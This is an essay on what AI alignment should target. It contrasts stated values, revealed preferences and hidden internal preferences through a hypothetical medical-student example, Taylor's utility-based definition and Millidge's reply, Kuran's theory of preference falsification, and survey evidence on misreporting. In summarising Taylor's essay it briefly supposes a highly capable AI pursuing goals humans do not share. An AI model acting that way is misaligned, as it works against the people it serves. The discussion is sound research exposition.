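# Stated Values, Hidden Preferences and What AI Should Be Aligned With

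## What does it mean to align AI with what a person values?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Writers in the field often describe the aim as making AI act on "human values". That phrase is ambiguous, because people regularly say they value one thing and act as if they wanted another. A system that serves what people say can do the opposite of one that serves whatever drives their behaviour. Whoever builds the system must choose an alignment target, meaning the thing about humans that the system should serve.

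### Mina's evenings

Suppose Mina, who is nineteen, tells her family she wants to be a doctor but spends every free evening painting. Her medical school entrance exam is four months away, and she has hardly opened the textbooks, though evenings are her only time to study. Without the exam, there might be no gap between what she says she wants and what she does, since many doctors paint. One night she asks an AI assistant to help her plan her evenings until the exam.

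Perhaps Mina is misreporting what she wants. Her parents have talked about their daughter the doctor since she was ten. She has known for a year that she would rather go to art school, but she says "medicine" because telling them the truth would start a row. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference other than one's own because of perceived social pressure. A strict study timetable would then only help Mina keep up a pretence. She could use time to build a portfolio, the art schools' deadlines and maybe some help raising the subject at home. The assistant should also be careful about what it writes in a calendar her parents can see.

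Or Mina may be mistaken about herself. Nobody is pressuring her and she means what she says, but she is attracted to the idea of being someone patients thank. She has never spent a day on a ward and would dislike most of what happens there. It is too early for the assistant to push her either way. Shadowing a junior doctor for a week would help her more than any timetable.

It is also possible that she is sincere and right about what she wants. She has thought hard about the life she wants and would defend medicine to anyone, but every evening, when she is tired, she paints anyway. In that case she needs the timetable she asked for, perhaps with her paints put away until Saturday. An assistant that concluded from her evenings that she "really" wanted to paint would be working against her.

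Her request and her evenings are the same in all of these versions, so an assistant that has only her message and her calendar cannot tell which Mina it is helping. Asking her may not settle the question. Someone who misreports to her family may well misreport to software, particularly if her parents pay for it, and someone who is mistaken about herself will sincerely repeat the mistake. Real people are also likely to be mixtures of these cases, since a daughter who has said "medicine" at dinner for nine years may half believe it by now.

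### The terms

*Stated values* are what a person says she values, in public or in private. In every version of the story, Mina says at the family table that she values medicine, though in the version where she is under pressure, she might say something else to a close friend.

*Revealed preference* is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. Mina has both her textbook and her easel within reach and goes to the easel, so by this measure she prefers an evening of painting to an evening of study. The observer can infer this without interviewing Mina or having a theory of how her mind works.

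An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that scores outcomes and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. If $U(o)$ is the score of an outcome $o$ and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that outcome when it takes action $a$, the agent picks the action for which

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

is largest. Suppose Mina were such an agent and could apply to medical school or to art school, but not to both. She gives 100 to becoming a doctor, 60 to becoming a painter and 10 to ending up with no place at all. She thinks she has a 0.3 chance of a place in medicine and a 0.8 chance of one in art, and for simplicity a place leads surely to the career. Then:

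- Medical school: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37
- Art school: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50

She applies to art school, even though becoming a doctor is the outcome she scores highest.

No brain works through every outcome in this way, but some researchers think it useful to model the brain as containing processes that approximate expected utility maximisers. *Internal optimiser preferences* are what those processes, if they exist, aim at. There might be one such process or several. These preferences include only what a person wants for its own sake. Mina wants good brushes only because she wants to paint, so her internal optimiser preferences would include painting (or something deeper that painting gives her) but not brushes.

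A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a learning system its reward signals. In humans the term covers the innate signals that train behaviour, such as the pleasantness of sugar, the unpleasantness of a burn, and probably some response to other people's approval. These signals can train a person to want something other than the signals themselves. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave an example from his own life in an online exchange with the researcher Beren Millidge (who posts as beren). Social drives and the situations he was in led him to think it good to act with integrity, and he now feels some pull towards integrity even when he is certain that nobody would catch him. Mina's painting could have a similar history, in which praise for her drawings at the age of six led to her painting alone as an adult and showing the results to no one.

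*Endorsed values* are the values a person stands by on reflection, whether or not she acts on them. They can differ from her stated values, because she may claim values she doesn't stand by and never mention some that she does. If Mina is lying to her parents, her stated value is medicine but her endorsed value is painting. If she means what she says but cannot keep away from the easel, medicine is both her stated and her endorsed value. If she has misjudged herself, she may not have an endorsed value yet, because what she would stand by depends on what she makes of that week on the ward.

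### Why a choice is not yet a preference

Revealed preferences can differ from internal optimiser preferences. Even if something inside Mina is maximising, her choices don't necessarily show what it maximises, because they also depend on her beliefs and can result from error or pressure. In the worked example above, she chose art school while scoring medicine higher. Here are four versions of Mina, all with the same 0.8 chance of a place in art and the same score of 10 for having no place.

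| Mina's situation | Score for doctor | Score for painter | Chance of a medical place, as she sees it | Medical school | Art school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers painting | 40 | 60 | 0.6 | 28 | 50 |
| She prefers medicine and thinks her chances poor | 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 37 | 50 |
| She prefers medicine, but the friends she shares a studio with would drop her for it (a cost of 20) | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 64 − 20 = 44 | 50 |
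| She prefers medicine and lets the deadline slip | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 64 | 50 |

All four Minas apply to art school. An observer who infers career preferences from the application form will be right about the Mina who prefers painting and wrong about the other three, and an assistant that relies on the observer will help those three poorly. If Mina underrates her chances, she needs the admission figures. With these scores, she would have chosen medical school if she had put her chances above about 0.44. If she missed the deadline, a timely reminder would have been enough.

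The case of Mina with the disapproving friends is less clear-cut. She cares about her friends, and keeping them is part of what she wants, so her choice does reveal her preference between art school with them and medical school without them. But it does not reveal how she ranks the two careers, and it would flip if the threat went away. For an AI system that can change a person's circumstances as well as choose for her within them, it matters which of these rankings the system follows.

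Pressure can therefore distort what people do as well as what they say. This weakens the common advice to learn what people want by watching their behaviour rather than listening to their words.

### Taylor's definition and a reply

The dispute over which of these things should be called "values" came up briefly in the discussion under "A case for AI alignment being difficult", an essay Jessica Taylor published on 31 December 2023. Taylor is a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of the essay is about how a highly capable AI could come to pursue goals that humans do not share. It begins by defining human values, because Taylor thinks talk of alignment is incoherent without at least a preliminary definition.

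Taylor assumes that the human brain can be modelled as containing one or more approximate expected utility maximisers, and she defines a person's values as what those maximisers optimise for, such as avoiding pain. She thinks that when people falsify their preferences, we should go by the maximisers' preferences, partly because they are harder to fake than speech.

Beren Millidge, in a comment on the essay, answered that human values are "mostly linguistic constructs" and that a mathematical utility function is the wrong way to represent them. He wrote that large language models already understand values as people express them in language, and that existing training methods align the models' output with those values reasonably well. Elsewhere he has described values as the product of a long process of social construction, influenced by innate drives and the demands of holding large groups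 together.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "values". In her reply to Millidge, Taylor allowed that "wants" might be a better term for what she meant, and she told another commenter that the field had made a mistake in saying "values" where it should have said "preferences". The online post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects more broadly that the phrase blurs what people prefer with what a writer using it thinks is morally good, and leaves open whether the "human" is one person, most people, or people as they will be after long reflection. Writers who use the phrase also often assume, without argument, that everyone would converge on the same values given enough time and information. In Mina's case, whether the world needs another doctor more than another painter is a moral question, and answering it would not tell anyone what she values. Taylor likewise treats alignment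 as one possible standard for judging an AI's goals, and sets aside the standards that moral philosophy might supply.

The issue is about more than a word, however, as Taylor's measure of alignment shows. She proposes judging an AI's utility function by taking the best possible world according to that function and asking how desirable that world is by human values. If $V$ is the AI's scoring of worlds, $w_V$ the world that $V$ ranks highest, and $U$ the human scoring, then the alignment of $V$ is $U(w_V)$. The measure uses $w_V$ because a capable enough system would push towards that world, past the middling outcomes on which many different goals agree.

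An assistant able to fully optimise for a $V$ built from Mina's stated values would bring about a world where she works on a surgical ward and has no free evenings. If $U$ is her internal optimiser preferences, and those favour painting, the assistant scores badly. If $V$ is instead built from her internal preferences, the assistant would put her in a studio for life. That outcome scores badly if $U$ is the endorsed values of the Mina who believes in medicine and keeps failing to study. The same assistant counts as aligned or misaligned depending on the choice of $U$, which the formula cannot determine.

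Serving a person's values is also different from sharing them. Mina may want to paint, but an assistant that simply copied that want would take up painting itself. In Taylor's example, Alice wants food in her own stomach, so to satisfy her, Bob has to feed Alice and not himself. Taylor thinks it is hard to specify in general how to translate between one agent's point of view and another's. Millidge was not convinced that this poses a special problem, since hardly any humans have trouble with it.

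Stated and hidden values can also differ on questions larger than one person's career. Another commenter pointed out that people say they value a peaceful and stable society, while any optimisers in their heads probably promote the interests of the individual, the family or the local group. An AI aligned with the optimisers might then help each group compete harder, leaving everyone with less of the peace they say they want. Taylor answered that she took the relevant values to be the optimisers' rather than the stated ones. She added that conflicts between people might call for better incentives or for social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

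Another commenter doubted that the builders of advanced AI need to settle any of this at the start. They could leave the nature of human values for later and build a system that follows its developers' instructions and checks with them when the stakes are high or an instruction is unclear. An assistant that took its instructions from Mina would then draw up the study timetable, perhaps after a question or two. This approach is a sensible way to avoid large mistakes, but in practice it initially gives priority to what Mina is willing to tell the assistant.

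## How does social pressure make people misstate what they want?

If an AI system relies on what people tell it, its builders need some idea of when people say things they don't mean. Timur Kuran developed a theory of this and coined the term "preference falsification" in a 1987 paper on voters. He later applied the theory to revolutions and, in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, to how whole societies form opinions.

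A person's *public preference* is the one she conveys to others. Her *private preference* is what she "would express in the absence of social pressures" (the book, quoted by the economics website Econlib). Kuran (1989) described it in *Sparks and prairie fires* as the position she would take in a secret ballot.

Not every silence or untruth counts as preference falsification. If Mina changes the subject whenever her father brings up medical school, she is censoring herself, which only withholds information. She falsifies her preference when she tells him she can't wait to start. Anyone trying to learn what she wants is worse off in that case, because a missing answer is at least visibly missing. A man who hides bad medical news from his dying brother is lying out of kindness about a fact, and isn't concealing a wish of his own. Someone who votes for her second choice because her first can't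 win does misrepresent her ranking, but nobody is watching her in the booth, so she isn't responding to social pressure. (Her vote also shows that a secret ballot doesn't always bring out what a voter most wants. Kuran's 1989 model has only two parties, so the problem doesn't come up there.)

### Three payoffs

In Kuran's book, a person deciding what to say weighs three payoffs. The *intrinsic* payoff comes from the outcome, such as whether a law passes or a regime survives. The *reputational* payoff comes from how other people treat her for the position she takes. The *expressive* payoff comes from speaking truthfully. People who misstate what they want feel resentment or humiliation, which grows the further their words are from what they want.

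In a large group, the intrinsic payoff hardly affects what a person says. Suppose a resident of a large town would pay £5,000 to stop a new road from running past her house, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that speaking up would change the council's decision. That chance is worth five pence to her. If most of her neighbours want the road, she would pay more than that to avoid a week of cold looks. Her choice therefore depends mainly on what the neighbours will think of her and how much she minds pretending.

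Kuran therefore leaves the outcome out of his 1989 model. If $x$ is a person's private preference and $y$ is the public preference she chooses, she picks the $y$ that maximises

$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reputational payoff and $N$ is the payoff from integrity, his name at the time for the expressive payoff. This simplification does not carry over to a family. What Mina says at dinner may well decide whether her parents pay for art school, so in her case the outcome belongs back in the sum.

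*Acceptable Discourse* offers a later theory of why people punish an opinion that has almost no effect on the outcome. Golman proposes that they treat opinions as signals of a person's values and judge her by the values they infer. Mina's parents might hear "art school" as a sign that she doesn't care about security, or about what they gave up for her education.

The integrity term separates Kuran's theory from an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join a revolution as soon as they would personally gain more by joining than by staying loyal. Kuran pointed to Iran in 1978 and 1979. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution from exile, but they switched at different times, and some stayed loyal at great risk even after the Shah had fallen. Kuran's explanation is that pretending was hardest for those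 who liked the Shah best. In a 1987 passage that the online essay *Quick Take* reproduces, he had made a similar point about ordinary politics, writing that some people oppose popular policies even though they know that they are powerless and that powerful groups will think worse of them for it.

The same pressure can distort actions. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) describes a person who joins a riot without wanting a change of government, only because he thinks staying out is dangerous.

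### How thresholds arise

In the 1989 model, the government's position is 0 and the opposition's is 1. Private preferences can lie anywhere between, but everyone has to side with one or the other in public. Each side's supporters give one another company, help and a sense of importance, so the reputational benefit of joining a side grows with the share of people already on it.

Kuran leaves the exact sizes of the payoffs open. For illustration, let the reputational payoff be 10 times the side's share of support, and the integrity payoff 10 times the closeness of that side to the person's private preference. A woman with a private preference of 0.8, fairly near the opposition, then faces these sums:

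| Share of people already dissenting | Her payoff from backing the government | Her payoff from dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 + 2 = 11 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| 20% | 8 + 2 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 30% | 7 + 2 = 9 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

She backs the government as long as fewer than 20 per cent of people dissent. At 20 per cent the payoffs are equal, and we can assume she speaks up. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) called this kind of switching point a *threshold*. He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. People with a threshold of zero are the instigators.

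Thresholds for dissent depend on rewards and punishments as well as on what people want, so they can fall while private preferences stay the same. Before the Iranian revolution, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, because he wanted to act before US President Jimmy Carter could press him on human rights. Such measures make dissent safer, even for people whose opinion of the government has stayed the same or slightly improved.

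### A society of ten

In a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran showed how much can depend on one person's threshold, the share of people who must already be dissenting publicly before that person joins them. In his example, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person dissents whatever the others do, which brings the share of dissenters to 10 per cent. Everyone else needs at least 20 per cent, so nobody joins her.

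Now suppose the second person has a bad encounter with an official, and his threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The one existing dissenter is then enough for him to join. Two dissenters make 20 per cent, so the third person joins. Three make 30 per cent, so the fourth joins, and this continues until nine people are dissenting. The tenth doesn't join, because his threshold of 100 per cent can't be reached without him.

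The average threshold has moved only from 47 per cent to 46, so a forecaster who tracked average discontent would have seen almost no change. The exact sequence of thresholds also matters. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the change in the second person's would have produced only two dissenters.

A cascade can also start without any change in thresholds if people come to expect more dissenters. Suppose everyone in the original society hears and believes that 20 per cent are dissenting. The second and third people then join the first, followed by everyone else up to the ninth. According to Kuran, Khomeini tried to shift expectations in this way by organising strikes and demonstrations to convince people that the Shah would soon fall, while telling close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

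Kuran also proposed a measure of how close a calm-looking society is to such a collapse, which he called its revolutionary potential. It is the rise in open dissent that a revolution would bring, minus the rise in *expected* dissent needed to start it, both as fractions of the population. In the original society of ten, nine people publicly support the government. A revolution would raise open dissent from 10 to 90 per cent, an increase of 0.8, and expected dissent would have to rise from 10 to 20 per cent, an increase of 0.1, to start it. The revolutionary potential is therefore 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

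Public statements are a poor guide to what these ten people want, both before and after the cascade. With the payoffs in the table, a person's threshold is 1 minus her private preference, so five of the ten lean towards the opposition, four lean towards the government and one is exactly in the middle. An observer who went by public statements would count nine supporters of the government before the cascade and nine opponents after it. Three of those nine opponents privately prefer the government they helped bring down. An AI system that learned this society's values from its public statements would make the same mistakes.

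Kuran thinks revolutionary governments so often turn on people who fought for them partly because the new leaders suspect, correctly, that some of their supporters are only pretending to agree with them.

People inside such a society have as much trouble as outsiders in telling who opposes the regime. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who, in a conversation about opposition among ordinary people under Hitler, asked how anybody would know what somebody else opposed. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. The Soviet Union, China and Britain backed him almost to the end.

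### When the pretence becomes sincere

A person who pretends to want something usually has to pretend to believe things as well. Suppose an engineer privately opposes import quotas but wants to pass as a supporter. She needs reasons, so she repeats that quotas save jobs and keeps quiet about how they affected costs at her firm. Kuran calls this *knowledge falsification*, which means misrepresenting what one knows because of perceived social pressure. It can do more lasting harm than the false preference it supports, because other people take what she says as evidence.

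Nobody can think through every issue alone, so most people's views on something like trade rest largely on what others say about it. Kuran's 1989 model took private preferences as given, but in his book they change, partly in response to what people hear in public, much of which may be false.

The effect is greatest across generations. If parents dislike an institution but praise it in front of their children, the children never hear the complaints. Unless their own experience turns them against the institution, they will probably keep it, partly from fear of their neighbours but mainly because nobody has told them what is wrong with it. Most of the public support would then remain even if the pressure disappeared. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a short summary of the theory, describes this as a change from "unthinkable", when people avoid an idea because others would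 condemn it, to "unthought", when the idea no longer occurs to them. In terms of thresholds, the children need to see more dissent than their parents did before they will join in, because they have fewer private complaints.

One of Kuran's main cases is the Indian caste system, which lasted for many centuries with little use of force. According to the doctrine of karma, people deserve their caste because of their conduct in earlier lives, and those who accept their place will have a better rebirth. Many ethnographers have found low-ranked Indians who admit to close friends that they doubt this, though many other low-ranked Indians have believed it. Those who conformed out of fear looked much like those who conformed out of conviction, and the public agreement of both groups made it easier for the next generation to believe.

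Dissidents in communist Eastern Europe risked prison to say what they thought, yet until Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s most of them remained committed to some form of socialism. Kuran's explanation is that their neighbours had kept quiet for decades about how badly the system worked, so even people who weren't hiding their views had formed them from a distorted record. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who had tried to reform his country's planned economy, wrote in 1986 that he and the other early reformers had been naive.

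The effect is likely to be strongest on questions that people can't check for themselves, including many moral and political ones. People can see that the shops are empty without any public debate. False beliefs also spread less easily where a few dissenters keep talking or where foreign ideas get in.

This complicates the plan of learning people's values by removing the pressure on them. A perfectly anonymous survey of the parents would show what they privately wanted, but the same survey of the children would show that they sincerely want what their parents had pretended to want. Making the survey anonymous doesn't settle whether a preference with that history is really the children's own.

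### Can anyone test the theory before the event?

Kuran's theory is hard to test because it implies that revolutions will keep taking people by surprise. It can explain a regime's sudden fall by saying that its subjects were hiding their discontent, and a regime's survival by saying that people's thresholds for joining the opposition didn't line up.

Kuran accuses historians of using hindsight to explain revolutions. He objects that writers who attribute the Iranian revolution to disappointment over falling oil revenues after 1975 ignore Turkey, Brazil and India, where economic shocks hurt many people in the 1970s and no revolution followed. But the three main cases in his 1989 paper (France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran) are also revolutions that did happen, and he chose them because they surprised people. A fair test would also need repressive regimes that survived, with some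 measure of how much discontent their subjects were hiding.

Kuran's theory would predict a problem with the testimony he relies on. Four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join the Shah's new party, and accounts from after 1979 report that many of them resented having to. But by then, former members had good reason to say they had been forced to join, whether or not it was true. Kuran acknowledges this in a note.

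Kuran gave two replies to the general complaint. In 1989 he argued that data on hidden preferences were scarce mainly because no theory had given anyone a reason to collect them, and he pointed to German survey researchers who were developing methods. He also warned that forecasts would affect the events they predicted, since announcing that a society is close to revolution could set one off or prompt the government to prevent it. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) answered that a critic could refute his prediction of further surprises by producing a theory that accurately predicts future revolutions, including when they will happen.

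The 1995 reply defends only the claim that revolutions are unpredictable. Unforeseen revolutions could have causes other than hidden discontent, and Macy and Evtushenko, in a 2020 article on threshold models, list preference falsification as one of several explanations for the events in Iran and the Soviet Union. People might also join a crowd because they think others know something they don't. In his review of Kuran's book, Rasmusen (1998) compares this to diners in a Korean restaurant letting one person choose the dishes, and complains that Kuran mentions the idea without fully incorporating it into the three payoffs. If the crowd changed people's minds, their earlier loyalty was sincere, and anyone trying to infer their values from their statements had no hidden preference to find.

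The earlier reply is more promising because it calls for evidence from before the event, and some has since turned up. Communist parties in Eastern Europe ran secret opinion surveys of their own citizens. The results, which became available after 1989, show more doubt about the system than people expressed in public, and a steep loss of faith after 1985. This supports the claim that people were hiding discontent, provided the respondents trusted the promise of anonymity. But the surveys do not show people's thresholds, so no one could have used them to predict when the regimes would fall.

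### Private preferences and the brain

Even if Kuran's theory is right, a private preference is still something a person would say. Without any pressure, the Mina who is lying to her parents would say "art school". The Mina who has misjudged herself would write "medicine" on a secret ballot, and so would the Mina who believes in medicine but paints every night. In Kuran's terms, neither of the last two is falsifying her preferences. How they spend their evenings may still reflect a process in the brain with a different goal, but his theory has no term for such a process. The theory gives good reason to distrust what people say in public, but the obvious remedy is to ask them in private, so it only partly supports Taylor's proposal to go by the brain's optimisers instead.

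The person in Kuran's model maximises $V$, which includes other people's approval and depends only partly on her private preference $x$. If some process in Mina's brain worked like that equation, her parents' good opinion would be part of its goal, and saying "medicine" at dinner might be the best way to achieve that goal. An assistant that served $V$ would then help her keep pretending to want medicine, while one that served $x$ would help her build a portfolio.

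## How far can people's reports of their own values be trusted?

A person who wrongly reports her values may know what they are and hide them, like the Mina who keeps art school secret from her parents. This is called *misreporting*. Or she may not know what they are, like the Mina who has misjudged medicine. This is called *self-ignorance*.

### The list experiment

Researchers can check some reports, such as whether a person voted, against records. Nobody keeps records of what people value, so researchers mostly compare what people say openly with what they say when nobody can trace the answer to them. Political scientists most often do this with a *list experiment*.

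Suppose a firm with 2,000 employees plans to move to another city, and 65 per cent of them say they support the move. A researcher who suspects that some say so only to please management randomly splits the employees into two halves. One half gets a list of four harmless statements, such as "I own a pet" and "I cycle to work". The other half gets the same list with a fifth statement, "I support the move". Each person says how many of the statements on their list are true of them, but not which ones.

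Say the average count is 2.1 for the short list and 2.5 for the long one. Because the division was random, the harmless statements should add about the same to both averages. On the long list, each supporter of the move adds one to her count and each opponent adds nothing, so the extra 0.4 means that 40 per cent support it. The remaining 25 of the 65 points would be preference falsification, though the researcher can't tell which employees are pretending. (The cover isn't perfect. Anyone who reports a count of five must support the move.)

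This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because only half the employees see the statement that matters and the answers about pets and bicycles add random variation. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculated that list estimates typically have about 14 times the variance of estimates from asking the same number of people directly. By their formula, the firm's true figure could plausibly be anything from 32 to 48 per cent. With only 200 employees, the range would be about 15 to 65 per cent, and the researcher couldn't rule out that all the declared supporters were sincere. Of the 264 list experiments Blair and colleagues collected, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth, even with its bias.

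A larger sample doesn't correct *artificial deflation*, people's tendency to undercount more as a list gets longer. If all the declared supporters were sincere, the average for the long list should be 2.75. But if a quarter of its readers lost track and missed one item, the average would drop to 2.5, and honest employees would appear to be pretending.

*Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments* (Kotsadam and Løvgren, 2025) reports an extreme case. More than 24,000 Norwegians received two lists designed to measure domestic violence. For both lists, the average number of statements people said applied to them was lower when the list included the sensitive statement. Taken literally, this would mean a negative number of victims. People may have lowered their whole count to avoid any association with the subject.

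Few researchers have been able to check list experiments against the truth about the same individuals. Kuhn and Vivyan (2022), in *The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, did this for voting in New Zealand and Britain. Some people lied about having voted when asked directly, but mistakes on the lists caused more error, so direct questions were more accurate overall. The only other such comparison in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a 2025 review by Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, concerned tax evasion by Ugandan firms. About 18 per cent of the evasion reported through the list was false, compared with 5 per cent for direct questions.

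### Were Russians pretending to support Putin?

Kuran's theory predicts that people misstate their views most where dissent is dangerous. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, tested this with repeated surveys of about 1,600 Russians each. In January 2015, one group was asked how many politicians on a list of three they supported, and the average answer was 1.11. Another group was given the same list with Vladimir Putin added, and the average was 1.92. The difference implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, close to the 86 per cent who said so when asked directly.

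When the team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, the lists put his support 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. That gap could reflect a large rise in preference falsification, or it could come from the method. The team had also made lists for the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Russians have little reason to lie about him, so any gap for Castro probably comes from the method.

| Person and survey | Support when asked directly | Support implied by the list | Gap in points |
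|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list | 19 to 23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022, among other leaders | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022, among other leaders | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Putin, June 2022, among everyday statements | 84% | 55% | 29 |
| Castro, June 2022, among everyday statements | 54% | 23% | 31 |

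In March 2021 the gap was about as large for Castro as for Putin. In June 2022, when the lists named other leaders, Putin's gap was 7 points larger than Castro's, but the difference may not mean that people were pretending to support Putin. Castro's support was 54% when people were asked directly and 14 points lower in the list estimate, a drop of about a quarter. The same proportional drop from Putin's 84% would be about 22 points, which would account for his whole gap.

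Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. Their list estimates for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny are weak evidence of it. In early 2021, just after his arrest, 20 to 22 per cent of Russians said they supported him when asked directly, and two of the three list estimates were slightly higher. If lists understate support for every politician, some Russians were hiding their support for Navalny.

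### How large is the bias on other subjects?

Blair and colleagues drew their 264 experiments from three decades of published and unpublished work. The researchers in each one expected people to overstate or understate something. In the table, a plus sign means more people claimed the view or behaviour when asked directly than the lists implied.

| Subject | Expected misreporting | Experiments | Average gap in points |
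|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Overstated | 21 | +14 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Understated | 13 | −8 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | 19 | −8 |
| Having voted | Overstated | 10 | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | 9 | +4 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | 12 | −1 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | 16 | −1 |

The gaps for having voted and for all three kinds of prejudice are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small gaps for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. A later note, *Errata*, corrects several figures in the article's text, including a wrong sign for attitudes to gay people, but leaves the article's conclusions unchanged.

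Artificial deflation may have skewed that result. It lowers list estimates on every subject, so it widens the gap between direct answers and list estimates where people overstate something and shrinks it where they understate something. Across all the experiments, the gap averaged 12 points where researchers expected overstatement and 3.5 where they expected understatement, and deflation may account for part of the difference. It could also cause list experiments to miss some hidden prejudice. Blair and colleagues say only that they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most subjects.

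People can be selective about what they hide. In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, which Blair and colleagues use as an example, a list experiment and a direct question gave similar figures for how many had received money from a party or politician. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure for how many had voted a certain way because of the money. People seem to have been willing to admit taking the money but not that it had influenced their vote.

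Saudi men answered candidly when asked whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, though they might have been expected to hide their views. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 anonymously online. When asked directly, 82 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to do so, and a list experiment put the figure at 80 per cent. Yet 92 per cent of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed. In a separate survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and their estimates were much further off than those of men who discussed it more often.

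The men's behaviour would have been a worse guide to their opinions than their words. Only 4 per cent of young married men in a national survey had a wife working outside the home, so an observer relying on revealed preference would have missed the men's support for women working. An experiment with 500 men in Riyadh showed that some were ready to act on this view, which they already held. The researchers told half of them how many others in their session supported women working. In this group, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent in the other group. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group.

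But people aren't always candid, even when they're anonymous. Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025), in *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, surveyed 4,000 Chileans online without recording who they were. When asked directly, 81 per cent said they would be comfortable supervising a gay employee, but the list experiment implied that only 57 per cent would be. The figures were 82 and 67 per cent for working closely with a gay colleague, and 87 and 66 per cent for having a gay supermarket cashier. The gap was larger among people who chose to give none of a possible prize to an LGBTQ charity, which suggests that some of it is real.

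It is harder to say how much of the gap is real. Each respondent saw two sets of harmless statements, one with the key statement added and one without. The estimated overstatement of comfort with a gay colleague ranged from 7 to 27 points, depending on the set and the statistical adjustments. If respondents undercounted on the longer lists, that would also widen the gap. Even by the list estimates, a majority of Chileans were comfortable in all three situations.

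The largest biases appear when researchers check reports of conduct against records. In the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 85 per cent of tax-evading firms in Uganda denied evading tax. But in Norwegian election surveys over five decades, 96 per cent of answers about voting matched the official register. The way researchers ask can also affect how many people misreport. In a Norwegian experiment, 4.2 per cent of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who answered online.

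These figures are about what people did, and people can misreport their conduct without misreporting their values. A business owner who falsely denies evading tax may still believe that people ought to pay it, and he might have no reason to lie if an interviewer asked him about that belief.

### When the answer costs nothing

People may also overstate what something is worth to them because they don't have to act on their answer. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay *hypothetical bias*. To measure it, experimenters might ask some people how much they would give to protect a forest, ask others for real donations, and compare the amounts.

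List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 studies and found that people overstated their valuations about threefold on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, took 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found a mean ratio of stated to actual payment of 2.6, but a median of only 1.35.

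A few extreme results can produce such a difference. Five studies with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 7.75 would have the same mean (2.6) and median (1.35). The median is the better guide to an ordinary case, and it implies that someone who says she would pay £50 would actually pay about £37. The gap seems to be smaller still for consumer goods. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) reports an average of 21 per cent across 77 studies.

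List and Gallet found that people exaggerate less for private goods than for public ones, so their answers can misrepresent which of the two they value more. Suppose a woman says she would pay £50 to protect a forest and £45 for a coat. If she overstates the first amount by half and the second by a fifth, she would really pay about £33 for the forest and £37.50 for the coat, so she values the coat more. If she overstated both by the same proportion, her answers would still rank them correctly.

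Some of this bias appears to be misreporting, because a promise to be honest reduces it. Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2013), in *Preference Elicitation Under Oath*, asked people to swear to tell the truth before bidding in an auction to protect dolphins. The highest bids fell, and fewer people bid zero just to opt out. The rest of the bias may be sincere error, as when Mina promises on Monday to study all week and means it, but doesn't follow through.

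### Do people know why they choose?

A list experiment hides people's answers from the interviewer, but it can't correct for what they won't admit to themselves, as Blair and colleagues point out. Their analysis also assumes that each person has one true answer to report.

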